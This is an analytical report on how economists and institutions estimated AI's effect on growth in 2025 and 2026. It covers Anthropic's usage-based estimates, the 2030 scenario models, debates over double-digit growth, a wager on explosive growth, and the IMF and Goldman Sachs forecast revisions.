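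*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The study also found that employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted new AI tools. Counts of finished work are better evidence of a gain than a model's guess about how long tasks take, but few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic does.

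The estimated savings are also too high because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and the easier examples of each. A lawyer might ask it to summarise a standard lease but summarise an unusual one without its help, and the formula applies the saving on the standard lease to both. Fewer than half of the chats in the January study were for work. A student's question can match a task that teachers do, but the time it saves the student is a poor measure of what a teacher would save. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a conversation matched to lecturing would reduce the time a teacher spends giving lectures.

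Randomised experiments avoid this kind of selection because the researchers choose the tasks. Anthropic lists earlier trials with savings of 14 to 56 percent, and some in which AI made people slower. Most tested older models, so part of the gap between their savings and Anthropic's 80 percent could be real progress. Replacing the 80 percent in Anthropic's formula with the 45 percent saving from Merali's experiment, which included newer models, gives about 0.7 percentage points a year, or 0.5 with bottlenecks. These are better estimates than 1.8 of what the AI of 2025 could add under full adoption. They are still about four to six times Acemoglu's figure, mainly because they assume that everyone uses AI wherever it helps.

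### Usage data since January 2026

Anthropic has published two more editions of its Economic Index, neither with a new growth estimate. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the average hourly wage for the kind of work people brought to Claude had fallen from $49.30 to $47.90, as more people asked about things like sports results and the weather. People who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, or 3 to 4 points more often when comparing similar tasks. If practice explains the difference, the discount for failures should shrink over time. But people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, which would leave the more successful ones in the sample.

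The original method relied on chat transcripts, which Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) says no longer fully capture AI use because agents now do long tasks. The median chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of messages, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a single human message. It is very hard to tell from one message whether the user then spent five minutes or three hours on the result.

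Researchers at METR had a similar problem when they applied Anthropic's time ratio to coding agents' transcripts. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) notes that when one agent starts another, the first agent's messages can look the same as a person's. A spot check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious errors, so the problem was probably small in that sample. It will grow if people have agents do more of the supervision.

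The June report also surveyed about 9,700 users, of whom 86 percent said AI made them faster and 69 percent said it improved the quality of their work. The survey left out infrequent users, and about 30 percent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers. The survey is good evidence that regular users value Claude, but it can't replace the missing measurements of time. In September, Anthropic took a different approach in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which lets readers choose their own assumptions about AI in 2030.

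Other developers have analyzed their usage data to describe how people use AI, without estimating growth. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* sorted messages by purpose and found that most were unrelated to work. Also in 2025, Tomlinson and co-authors at Microsoft used conversations with its Copilot chatbot to score how well AI suits the activities of each occupation. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on set tasks and does not draw on usage data.

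### The company's interest in the answer

A large growth estimate helps a company that sells AI because it suggests that customers will gain and that investors are right to pay for more computing power. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative noted that in May 2026 Acemoglu discussed technology companies' recruitment of economists. Such recruitment could distort research even if no one falsifies data, because the company decides which questions its economists work on and which results it publishes. Outside economists who hope for a job or access to data may also soften their criticism.

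Anthropic's record on this subject is better than its conflict of interest alone would suggest. It published the exact instructions it gave Claude, listed most of the objections to its method, and within two months released adjustments that cut its headline figure by more than half. Its robot study reached a conclusion unfavorable to robot makers. However, Anthropic published the headline figure of 1.8 points first and put the lower figures in the fourth chapter of a long report.

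Much of the relevant evidence would not exist without the companies. Surveys depend on what people remember, and experiments cover a few tasks at a time. Anthropic says its research institute has access to "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" (Anthropic's description of the institute). This is true of users' conversations with its models, which is a good reason for company economists to study them, but it also means outsiders can't properly check the results.

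Anthropic releases data for each task, so anyone can recalculate the growth estimate with a different cutoff or elasticity, but people outside the company can't read the conversations to check whether a task really took 11 minutes. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design and run their own studies of Claude usage, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Anthropic chose the groups, which came from Stanford, Oxford and METR (*Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*, 2026). They used Anthropic's analysis tool and received aggregate data.

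That arrangement protects users' privacy and gives outsiders some control over the questions, but the time estimates remain untested because the transcripts lack the information needed to test them. Researchers would need users who agree to record how long they work to finish a task, including checking the result, and a comparison group who do the same tasks without AI. Anthropic could recruit such users more easily than anyone else, and an outside group could run the study.

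## Scenario models and the dispute over double-digit growth

Anthropic used usage data to estimate how much the AI of 2025 could add to growth if everyone adopted it. To forecast growth in 2030, economists must also guess how capable AI will be by then and how much firms will use it. Some now publish several scenarios with different assumptions instead of a single forecast.

Readers can check a scenario's reasoning and see which assumption they dispute, but without probabilities they can't work out how large an effect to expect. In the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent higher because of AI. The expected gain is 4.8 percent if the scenarios have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent, and 8.6 percent if the probabilities are 50, 35 and 15 percent, but the paper gives no reason to prefer either set.

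News reports often omit the assumptions behind scenarios. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) described the highest scenario as an internal model's projection that US output could approach $44 trillion. A day earlier, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) had also given the modest case, $34.1 trillion.

### Three paths to 2030

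The paper, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, extends Acemoglu's formula:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × affected tasks × diffusion × log cost decline

Affected tasks are the share of all work, weighted by pay, that AI could help with or take over. Diffusion is the share of that work people actually do with AI. The log cost decline measures the saving each time AI is used, and a value of 0.45 means the cost falls by 36 percent. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

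| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion in 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Log cost decline | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
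| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Each of the three main inputs is only 2.5 to 3 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Because the formula multiplies them, the TFP gain is about 20 times as large.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, that AI affects 14 percent of work and people use it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. The paper's adoption curves imply that by January 2028 this share would be about 2 percent in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7.5 percent in the extreme one. Good surveys of AI use could therefore start to rule out a scenario well before 2030, and Korinek and colleagues think it may become clearer within a year or two which scenario is the right one.

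### What drives the results

The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. If AI makes a task 10 percent cheaper, firms buy only about 5 percent more of it, so they spend less on it and need fewer people to do it. Some of the displaced workers must find work that AI does not affect, such as construction. The 0.5 figure comes originally from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates vary, some below one and some above.

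The same elasticity of substitution applies between two instances of the same task. In the model, a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer are therefore poor substitutes, although a client who only wants the contract checked might see them as nearly the same.

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because firms add capital and because automation makes capital more important in production. How much capital firms add depends on the assumed response of investment to higher returns. If that response is one-third as strong, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32.4 to 21.3 percent. If investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return, the gain is 43.3 percent.

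Faster invention contributes almost nothing by 2030. In the model, research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so it rises as the economy grows. Even in the extreme scenario, this makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. If the increase in research lasted, it would eventually raise the stock by about 10 percent, but that would take decades.

This result depends on how the model treats research. In the model, new ideas make workers more productive but do not improve AI, and tasks that AI cannot do continue to limit research. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the effect is likely a lower bound. Any speedup from AI improving itself has to be included in the assumed path of cost savings, which the reader chooses and the model does not determine.

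The model covers only office, professional, managerial and sales work, which employs 62 percent of American workers. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would make growth faster and is the main reason the model stops at 2030. It also leaves out the drop in demand when people who lose their jobs spend less, which would cause further job losses and slow growth. In the extreme scenario, leaving out weak demand probably matters more by 2030, because unemployment is 11.9 percent and robots are still too expensive for most physical work.

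Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 and growth of 5.3 percent a year, close to the substantial scenario.

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public about growth directly, the median answer was 2.5 percent. The gap between this and the model's higher figure is partly due to timing, since the institute's survey ended in February. But people may also fail to connect their views on AI with their views on the economy, or the model may overestimate the growth that modest expectations imply. The model's figure also relies on the 3,259 people who answered every question.

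### Which forecasts belong to which scenario

Korinek and colleagues match the modest scenario to estimates by Acemoglu and the OECD. They match the substantial scenario to estimates by Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, Baily and co-authors, Aghion and Bunel, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model. For the extreme scenario, they cite work on artificial general intelligence, including Korinek and Suh's scenarios, Davidson's 2023 model, GATE, and *AI 2027*, a fictional account of rapid AI progress.

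Some of these forecasts match their scenarios only loosely. Penn Wharton expected a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, which is less than the modest scenario produces by 2030. The top of the OECD's range for the United States, 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, would add about 8 percent in six years, which fits the substantial scenario better. Goldman's 1.5 points a year also fits the substantial scenario, but only if its ten years of gains began around 2024, whereas Goldman counted them from wide adoption.

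### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

Charles Jones, one of the paper's five authors, has also co-written one of the main arguments for expecting slow growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measured how much automation contributed to past growth and used the result to simulate future growth. They call tasks that machines cannot yet do "weak links" because a shortage of any one of them limits total output.

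They combined an estimate of how many tasks machines had taken over with official figures on output, capital and labour for American private business since 1950 and for five industries. No statistics office records the share of tasks that machines do, so they had ChatGPT list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one over the years. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

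The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks on which labour is most expensive. It implies that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, so automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth since then would not have happened.

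ChatGPT's estimates of the automation rate are the least reliable part of this analysis. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the history would provide little evidence that new automation was the main source of growth.

Jones and Tonetti also calculated how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same:

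output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that goes to those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution. They prefer a σ of 0.3.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid work, 33% of GDP | +14% | +50% | +238% |

At their preferred value, perfect automation of a third of the economy raises output by less than 20 percent. But the formula leaves the freed workers and machines idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, output there would rise by half, and the total gain would be almost 80 percent. Not everyone could move, so the likely gain is between these two figures.

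Jones and Tonetti project growth with a model in which new ideas improve machines, which leads to more automation, output and research. In one simulation, machines improve relative to people at the pace seen across private business. Growth then rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. An earlier draft, from January, put that gain at 19 percent.

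In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulated growth rate is already 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the normal rate, so the simulation is better read as an upper extreme than a forecast.

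The long-run result is fragile. The model has a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself, Φ, and if it is below one, growth settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. For private business Φ is 0.95, which gives 19 percent a year with population growth of 1 percent, or 6 percent with growth of 0.33 percent. At a Φ of 0.8 and population growth of 1 percent, the answer is 4 percent, and above one there is no limit. The January draft put Φ above one. The slow start is more robust, since both drafts show only a small gain over the next few decades when machines improve at the pace of private business.

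### The case for growth above 10 percent

Many people who build AI expect much faster growth, and Moll and Imas quote several of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, a view Elon Musk endorsed. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year.

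These forecasts of "explosive" growth differ widely. After ten years, an economy growing by 15 percent a year is four times its original size. At 30 percent it is 14 times as large, and at 100 percent about 1,000 times. Musk's near-term guess is far lower. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) reports that he expects AI to raise US growth from about 2 percent to about 4 percent in 2027.

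The economic argument for double-digit growth, which Davidson made in 2021, is that an economy could use its extra output to build more AI workers. Moll and Imas accept this logic and note that a slightly extended textbook model produces explosive growth with ordinary-looking parameter values.

Double-digit growth may not require full automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the GATE model produces growth above 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them.

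In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu pointed to past accelerations in growth, as Davidson had, and added that countries catching up with richer ones have grown by more than 10 percent a year many times. This is good evidence that an economy can build factories and change how people work that quickly, but weaker evidence about the United States, because those countries could copy technology and methods already developed elsewhere.

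### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas think that AI's abilities will keep growing explosively but that GDP will not. They call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast. They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before choosing a growth rate. At 16.6 percent annual growth, Americans would be ten times as rich in 15 years and 100 times as rich in 30. This exercise is a useful check on careless numbers, but difficulty imagining an outcome is weak evidence against it.

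Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five conditions, all of which must hold.

**Fast automation across the economy.** In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15.4 percent when people use AI for 30 percent of all work, so automation need not be complete, but it must be very fast. In the paper's curves, AI's share of work rises from about 17 to 30 percent during 2029 alone. The share in mid-2026 was 1.4 percent.

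Peter McCrory, who also co-wrote the paper, has explained why firms may be slower. Zhao (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese account of a September discussion, reports his view that large firms may gain little from AI until they reorganise their data and give the models the background information they need.

**Continued spending on what AI automates.** If AI makes some products cheaper and people spend the savings on things it cannot make, those things limit growth. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move toward a "relational sector", in which customers value a product partly because a particular person made or provided it. He compares this to the shift of American labor from farming, which once employed 40 percent of workers, to factories and offices.

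The shift in spending away from automated tasks would slow growth eventually, but it does not rule out several very fast years. The extreme scenario already assumes this shift. In Jones and Tonetti's example, a gain of almost 80 percent would add about 6 percentage points a year to growth if it took ten years and 12 points if it took five.

Spending patterns also affect how well GDP measures prosperity. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so a product that becomes almost free soon counts for little, even if people have much more of it. The economist Philip Trammell argues that general-purpose robots could make prosperity explode without GDP doing so, or the reverse. Moll and Imas also say that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits. Part of the dispute may therefore be about how well GDP measures prosperity, and people in the AI industry could be right about living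 standards even if they are wrong about GDP growth.

Rapid growth requires buyers for the output and investment to produce it. In the extreme scenario, total wages in 2030 are only 0.5 percent higher than they would be without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. If the owners of capital saved most of their gains and firms saw too few customers to invest, output would fall short of what the economy could produce. A government could prevent much of this shortfall by transferring money to people who would spend it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would replace the income that office and professional workers lose, but no country has ever made a transfer that large in response to new technology.

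The amount of investment is a harder problem. In the model, capital is normally worth about 3.5 years of output. A stock 56 percent larger than normal in 2030 would require extra capital worth about 2.2 times US GDP in 2024, nearly all of it built after mid-2026. Unless much of that capital came from abroad, it would take roughly half of everything the country produced in those years, on top of ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They argue that investors around the world finance computing and that firms can build computing capacity in a year or two. Those are fair reasons to expect an investment boom, but probably not one this large by 2030.

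**No destructive cyber incidents.** AI could help attackers shut down banks, power grids or factories. One attack that cost 3 percent of a year's output would lower growth that year, but growth would rebound once firms repaired the damage. To keep growth at 10 percent instead of 15, losses would have to rise by about 5 percent of GDP every year. This is the least convincing of the five conditions, though the fear of attacks could slow AI adoption.

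**Explosive progress in technology.** Without faster invention, growth from automation eventually fades as fewer tasks remain to automate. Growth can still surge briefly, and in the extreme scenario it reaches 15.4 percent even though new ideas add less than 1 percent to productivity. Over decades, growth depends heavily on whether AI can speed up the physical parts of research, such as running clinical trials and building test equipment, as well as the thinking.

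Moll and Imas are therefore wrong that all five conditions must hold for double-digit growth in a single year. But their scepticism about the next decade is reasonable, because very fast automation and a huge rise in investment would have to happen together. The conditions on spending and invention matter much more for growth that stays above 10 percent for many years.

A baseline of 4 to 5 percent is itself far above normal. It is close to the substantial scenario's 5.4 percent and higher than the 3 to 4 percent a year economist Gad Levanon expects through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

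### The bet on growth through 2033

In August 2026 Moll bet against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side loses if US real GDP per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession does not count, because growth is measured from the earlier peak.

Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against $25,000 each from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side would win the bet under the extreme scenario. The scenario's 15.4 percent growth is a logarithmic rate, equal to an ordinary increase of 16.6 percent, or about 16 percent per person.

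The four-to-one odds imply a 20 percent chance of explosive growth, but neither side has to believe that figure. Someone who thinks the chance is 2 percent would take Moll's side, and someone who thinks it is 60 percent would take MacAskill's. Money would also be worth less to most winners if the country had just become much richer, so people who expect fast growth have reason to demand better odds than their beliefs alone would require. MacAskill avoids part of this problem because his winnings would go to charity.

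Moll's bet sets a lower bar than an earlier one between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if world output or world energy use rises more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. Moll's bet will be settled about nine years sooner, but it does not test his essay's main claim. If growth per person reached 12 percent a year in the early 2030s, Moll would collect his $10,000 even though growth had passed the 10 percent he called extremely unlikely.

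## How institutions revised their own forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Regular forecasts of the same quantity by one institution show how expectations change. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the IMF published five forecasts of world growth for 2026. Goldman Sachs has estimated AI's effect on the US economy since 2023.

AI can raise growth forecasts in two ways. Building data centres and making chips adds to demand while the building goes on. Using AI may also let people produce more per hour, a gain that arrives later and lasts longer. A forecast can therefore rise because companies are spending more on AI, even if the forecaster has not changed their view of AI's effect on productivity. This is mostly why the IMF raised its growth forecast in 2026.

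### How spending on AI enters GDP

To calculate GDP, statisticians add spending on new data centres and subtract imports. If an American company spends $100 million on a data centre and $80 million of that goes to chips and servers from Asia, the project adds only $20 million to US GDP. The effect on growth also depends on how much spending rises from one year to the next:

contribution to growth = (1 − m) × (increase in AI spending / last year's GDP)

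where m is the share of the extra spending that goes to imports. The table applies this to an imaginary economy, with all amounts measured against GDP in year 0.

| Year | AI spending, % of GDP | Contribution to growth with no imports, pp | Contribution with 80% imported, pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | | |
| 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.06 |

In year 2 companies spend as much as in year 1, so their spending adds nothing to growth. In year 3 they spend less than in year 2, which reduces growth even though they still spend more than in year 0. But if AI raises productivity so that workers produce 0.5 percent more in year 1, output stays 0.5 percent higher for as long as they keep using it.

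For the world as a whole, m is zero because one country's imports are another's exports. An order for servers can leave American GDP almost unchanged while raising South Korea's and adding the order's full value to world output.

The two channels overlap in productivity statistics. When orders rise quickly, firms run their existing plants harder before they hire, which raises output per hour for a while. Continuum Economics' *AI and U.S. Productivity* (2026) predicts a cyclical lift of this kind from chip and data-centre construction between 2026 and 2030, and a structural gain from using AI mainly in the 2030s. It warns that some people will mistake the cyclical lift for the structural gain. A forecaster would make that mistake by raising a long-run productivity forecast because of a building boom.

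### The IMF's five forecasts for 2026

In October 2025 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025). A year later it expected 3.1 percent again, but the forecast had moved several times in between:

| Forecast | World growth in 2026 | World growth in 2027 | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3.1% | | |
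| January 2026 | 3.3% | 3.2% | Technology investment, easing trade tensions, government spending and easy credit |
| April 2026, leaving out the war | 3.4% | 3.2% | A stronger economy than expected |
| April 2026, as published | 3.1% | 3.2% | War in the Middle East |
| July 2026 | 3.0% | 3.4% | Longer energy disruption, partly offset by demand for technology |
| October 2026 | 3.1% | 3.4% | AI infrastructure investment |

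The January upgrade of 0.2 percentage points came before the war and shows the spending channel most clearly. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) gives the surge in technology investment, especially in AI, as a key reason for the economy's strength. Technology investment had reached its highest share of US output since 2001. But several other conditions had also improved, so AI spending accounts for only part of the upgrade.

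The war then hid most of AI's effect on the headline growth forecast. The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026) forecast world growth of 3.4 percent without the war and 3.1 percent with it. In July the IMF assumed that the Strait of Hormuz, an important route for oil tankers, would begin to reopen that month. In October it moved that date to March 2027 and raised its assumed oil price for 2026 from $89 to $96 a barrel. It still raised its growth forecast slightly, which Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributes largely to continued strong investment in AI infrastructure.

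Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF estimated the strait's closure lowered world growth in 2026 by a net amount of about 0.3 points. Without the closure, the October 2026 forecast would have been roughly 3.4 percent, 0.3 points above the forecast of a year earlier. AI investment, lower US tariffs and other factors contributed to that improvement. The IMF cut the average tariff rate it assumed from 18.7 percent in October 2025 to 13.5 percent in April 2026.

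IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva described the energy shock and AI-led investment as "two big opposing forces", according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). An unchanged forecast of 3.1 percent is therefore a poor guide to whether the IMF thought AI mattered. So is the higher forecast for 2027, since much of it reflects recovery from the war. In July the IMF expected growth in the Middle East and Central Asia to jump from 0.7 percent in 2026 to 6.5 percent in 2027.

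### Countries that sell the hardware

The IMF's forecasts for individual countries separate the effects of AI and the war more clearly than its world total does. South Korea makes many of the chips used in AI data centres, but it also imports much of its energy from the Middle East, so the war should have lowered its growth forecast. In July the IMF instead raised its forecast for Korean growth in 2026 from 1.9 to 2.6 percent. The IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) attributes the increase to strong AI hardware exports and investment.

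The upgrade followed a first quarter in which Korea grew at an annual rate of 7.5 percent, compared with the 1.8 percent the IMF had projected in April. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) beat their first-quarter forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3.

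Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the IMF kept its 2026 forecast for the United States at 2.3 percent in July, although the United States and China together account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. The upgrades went mainly to the countries that sell the equipment. If the IMF had been raising its forecasts because it expected AI to make office workers more productive, the forecast for the United States should have risen more than those for Thailand or Malaysia.

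In October, 32 economies accounted for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April, and the IMF lowered its forecasts for about 47 percent of economies. Spending on AI can raise world growth without benefiting most countries, including many poor ones that import energy and make no chips.

### What the IMF assumed about productivity

The July update contains the clearest evidence on the second channel. In it, the IMF assumed that the AI-driven technology cycle would moderate and that there would be "no exogenous boost to productivity growth". An exogenous boost is one that forecasters add from outside their model because they expect an effect that the data do not yet show. The IMF left out any extra gain from AI use, though it said that faster adoption could lift growth above its forecast.

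Six months earlier, in January, the IMF had estimated that if AI began to deliver the productivity its promoters expected, world output in 2026 would be 0.3 percent higher than in the baseline. Adding this gain to the January forecast would have raised growth from 3.3 to 3.6 percent. In another IMF scenario, a moderate fall in AI stocks and tighter credit would lower growth by 0.4 percentage points, to 2.9 percent. If both outcomes were equally likely, including them would barely change the average, so leaving both out was reasonable for a one-year forecast.

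The IMF changed its growth forecast repeatedly in this period but left the upper end of its estimate of AI's effect unchanged. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* gives the IMF's January estimate for the medium term as 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would add 1 to 8 percent to world output over a decade. The top of that range equals the 0.8 figure in the IMF's 2024 work.

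The forecasts may still include some of AI's effect. In July, the IMF listed "productivity strength" among the things supporting US growth. IMF economists start from recent data, so if AI has already raised US output per hour, a forecast that continues the recent trend implicitly includes that gain. The July assumption rules out only a further acceleration.

The October forecast shows little sign that the IMF had changed its view of AI. According to Kurtenbach, the IMF again assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate. A productivity gain from AI would probably appear early in the United States, but the IMF kept its forecast for US growth at 2.3 percent for 2026 and raised it only from 2.2 to 2.3 percent for 2027. Xinhua reports that policymakers at the October meetings credited AI with "unprecedented productivity momentum" in some advanced economies, but the IMF attributed its October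 upgrade mainly to investment. IANS's *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026) reports that in April Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that macroeconomic data did not yet reflect AI adoption.

A drop in AI spending could also lower a growth forecast, even if AI's capabilities didn't change. If investors decided that AI companies would earn less than they had hoped, the companies would build fewer data centres. The IMF noted that advanced processors may need frequent replacement, which would raise costs and require more borrowing. It judged American stocks to be about half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom, but the stock market has grown from 132 percent of US output in 2001 to 226 percent. Even a modest fall in stock prices could therefore make households spend noticeably less.

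### Goldman Sachs and the imported chips

In November 2026 a Goldman Sachs team under Jan Hatzius, who also led the bank's 2023 estimate, calculated that AI spending was adding only about 0.1 percentage points to US real GDP growth. American companies were spending about $600 billion a year on AI-related investment, roughly 2 percent of GDP. The team found that the effect was small mainly because most of the money went to imported chips and servers, according to a Taiwanese news report by 方 (2026), *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*.

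Goldman had earlier argued that imports entirely offset AI investment in 2025, leaving no net contribution. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes this and puts the 2025 contribution at 0.4 points. Morningstar argues that the zero estimate leaves out buildings, equipment other than computers, such as cooling and power systems, and spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. Such spending adds directly to GDP, unlike purchases that statisticians treat as running costs. Morningstar adds another 0.2 points because it believes official figures understate investment in computer equipment.

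Morningstar is right that a full estimate must include buildings, because American data centres have to be built in America. Official evidence also supports Goldman's point about imports. The IMF found that US technology spending grew strongly in the last quarter of 2025, but that its high import share offset the effect on GDP. Goldman's later figure of 0.1 and Morningstar's 0.4 are both small relative to the spending involved, though they probably cover different periods and so are not strictly comparable.

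The spending may add less than 0.4 points once central banks respond. If AI investment pushes up demand and prices, the Federal Reserve may keep interest rates higher, which would lead people to build fewer houses and buy fewer cars. Morningstar notes that in this case AI spending would mainly raise interest rates rather than GDP. Higher productivity would ease this pressure by letting the economy produce more without adding to inflation.

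None of this revises Goldman's estimate of what AI use could do for productivity. The bank's figures since 2023 belong to two separate series:

| Date | Channel | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Productivity | Eventual gain in US labour productivity growth | 1.5 pp a year for ten years |
| October 2023 | Productivity | Contribution to US GDP growth | 0.1 pp in 2027, 0.4 pp in 2034 |
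| June 2024 | Productivity | Total US productivity gain over the coming decade | 9% |
| For 2025 | Spending | Contribution to US GDP growth | About zero |
| November 2026 | Spending | Contribution to US GDP growth | About 0.1 pp |

The 0.1 in the second row is the gain that Goldman expected from using AI in 2027, while the 0.1 in the last row is the effect of buying equipment. The difference between the first and last rows therefore does not mean that the bank cut its estimate by more than 90 percent. In November, Hatzius's team described building AI infrastructure as a change that would take decades, and expected attention to turn to whether companies can convert computing power into productivity and profit.

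### Why the spending effect may fade in 2027

Goldman expects investment by the largest cloud companies to peak at about 1.5 percent of US GDP in the last quarter of 2026 and then decline as a share of the economy. The boost to growth would peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) also describes Goldman's views. Its headline is compatible with this forecast because AI can remain the largest driver of business investment even while its contribution to growth shrinks, as in year 2 of the imaginary economy.

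The world figures look stronger. EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman expects AI investment to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027. If the largest American cloud companies' share of this investment falls over that period, other companies and countries will have to supply most of the increase. The extra $0.7 trillion is about 0.6 percent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. Because imports cancel out at world level, this is a large potential boost to growth.

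Part of the increase may reflect higher chip prices, because Goldman does not adjust its figures for inflation. AI projects may also take workers, electricity and credit from other investment. But if most of the increase reflects more real investment and does not displace other investment, the IMF's forecast of 3.4 percent for 2027 is too low, because the IMF assumes that the technology boom will moderate. The IMF could then raise that forecast substantially without changing its assumption about productivity.

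### Revisions to the productivity estimate

The OECD economists raised their estimate of AI's effect on productivity, apparently in 2025, when they allowed for the possibility that AI would spread as fast as mobile phones did. Their 2026 figure, converted to labour productivity, is about the same as the top of the 2025 range.

The European Central Bank's figures show no clear revision. The ten-year total in its blog post falls within the range its chief economist, Philip Lane, gave in March 2026 for different rates of AI adoption.

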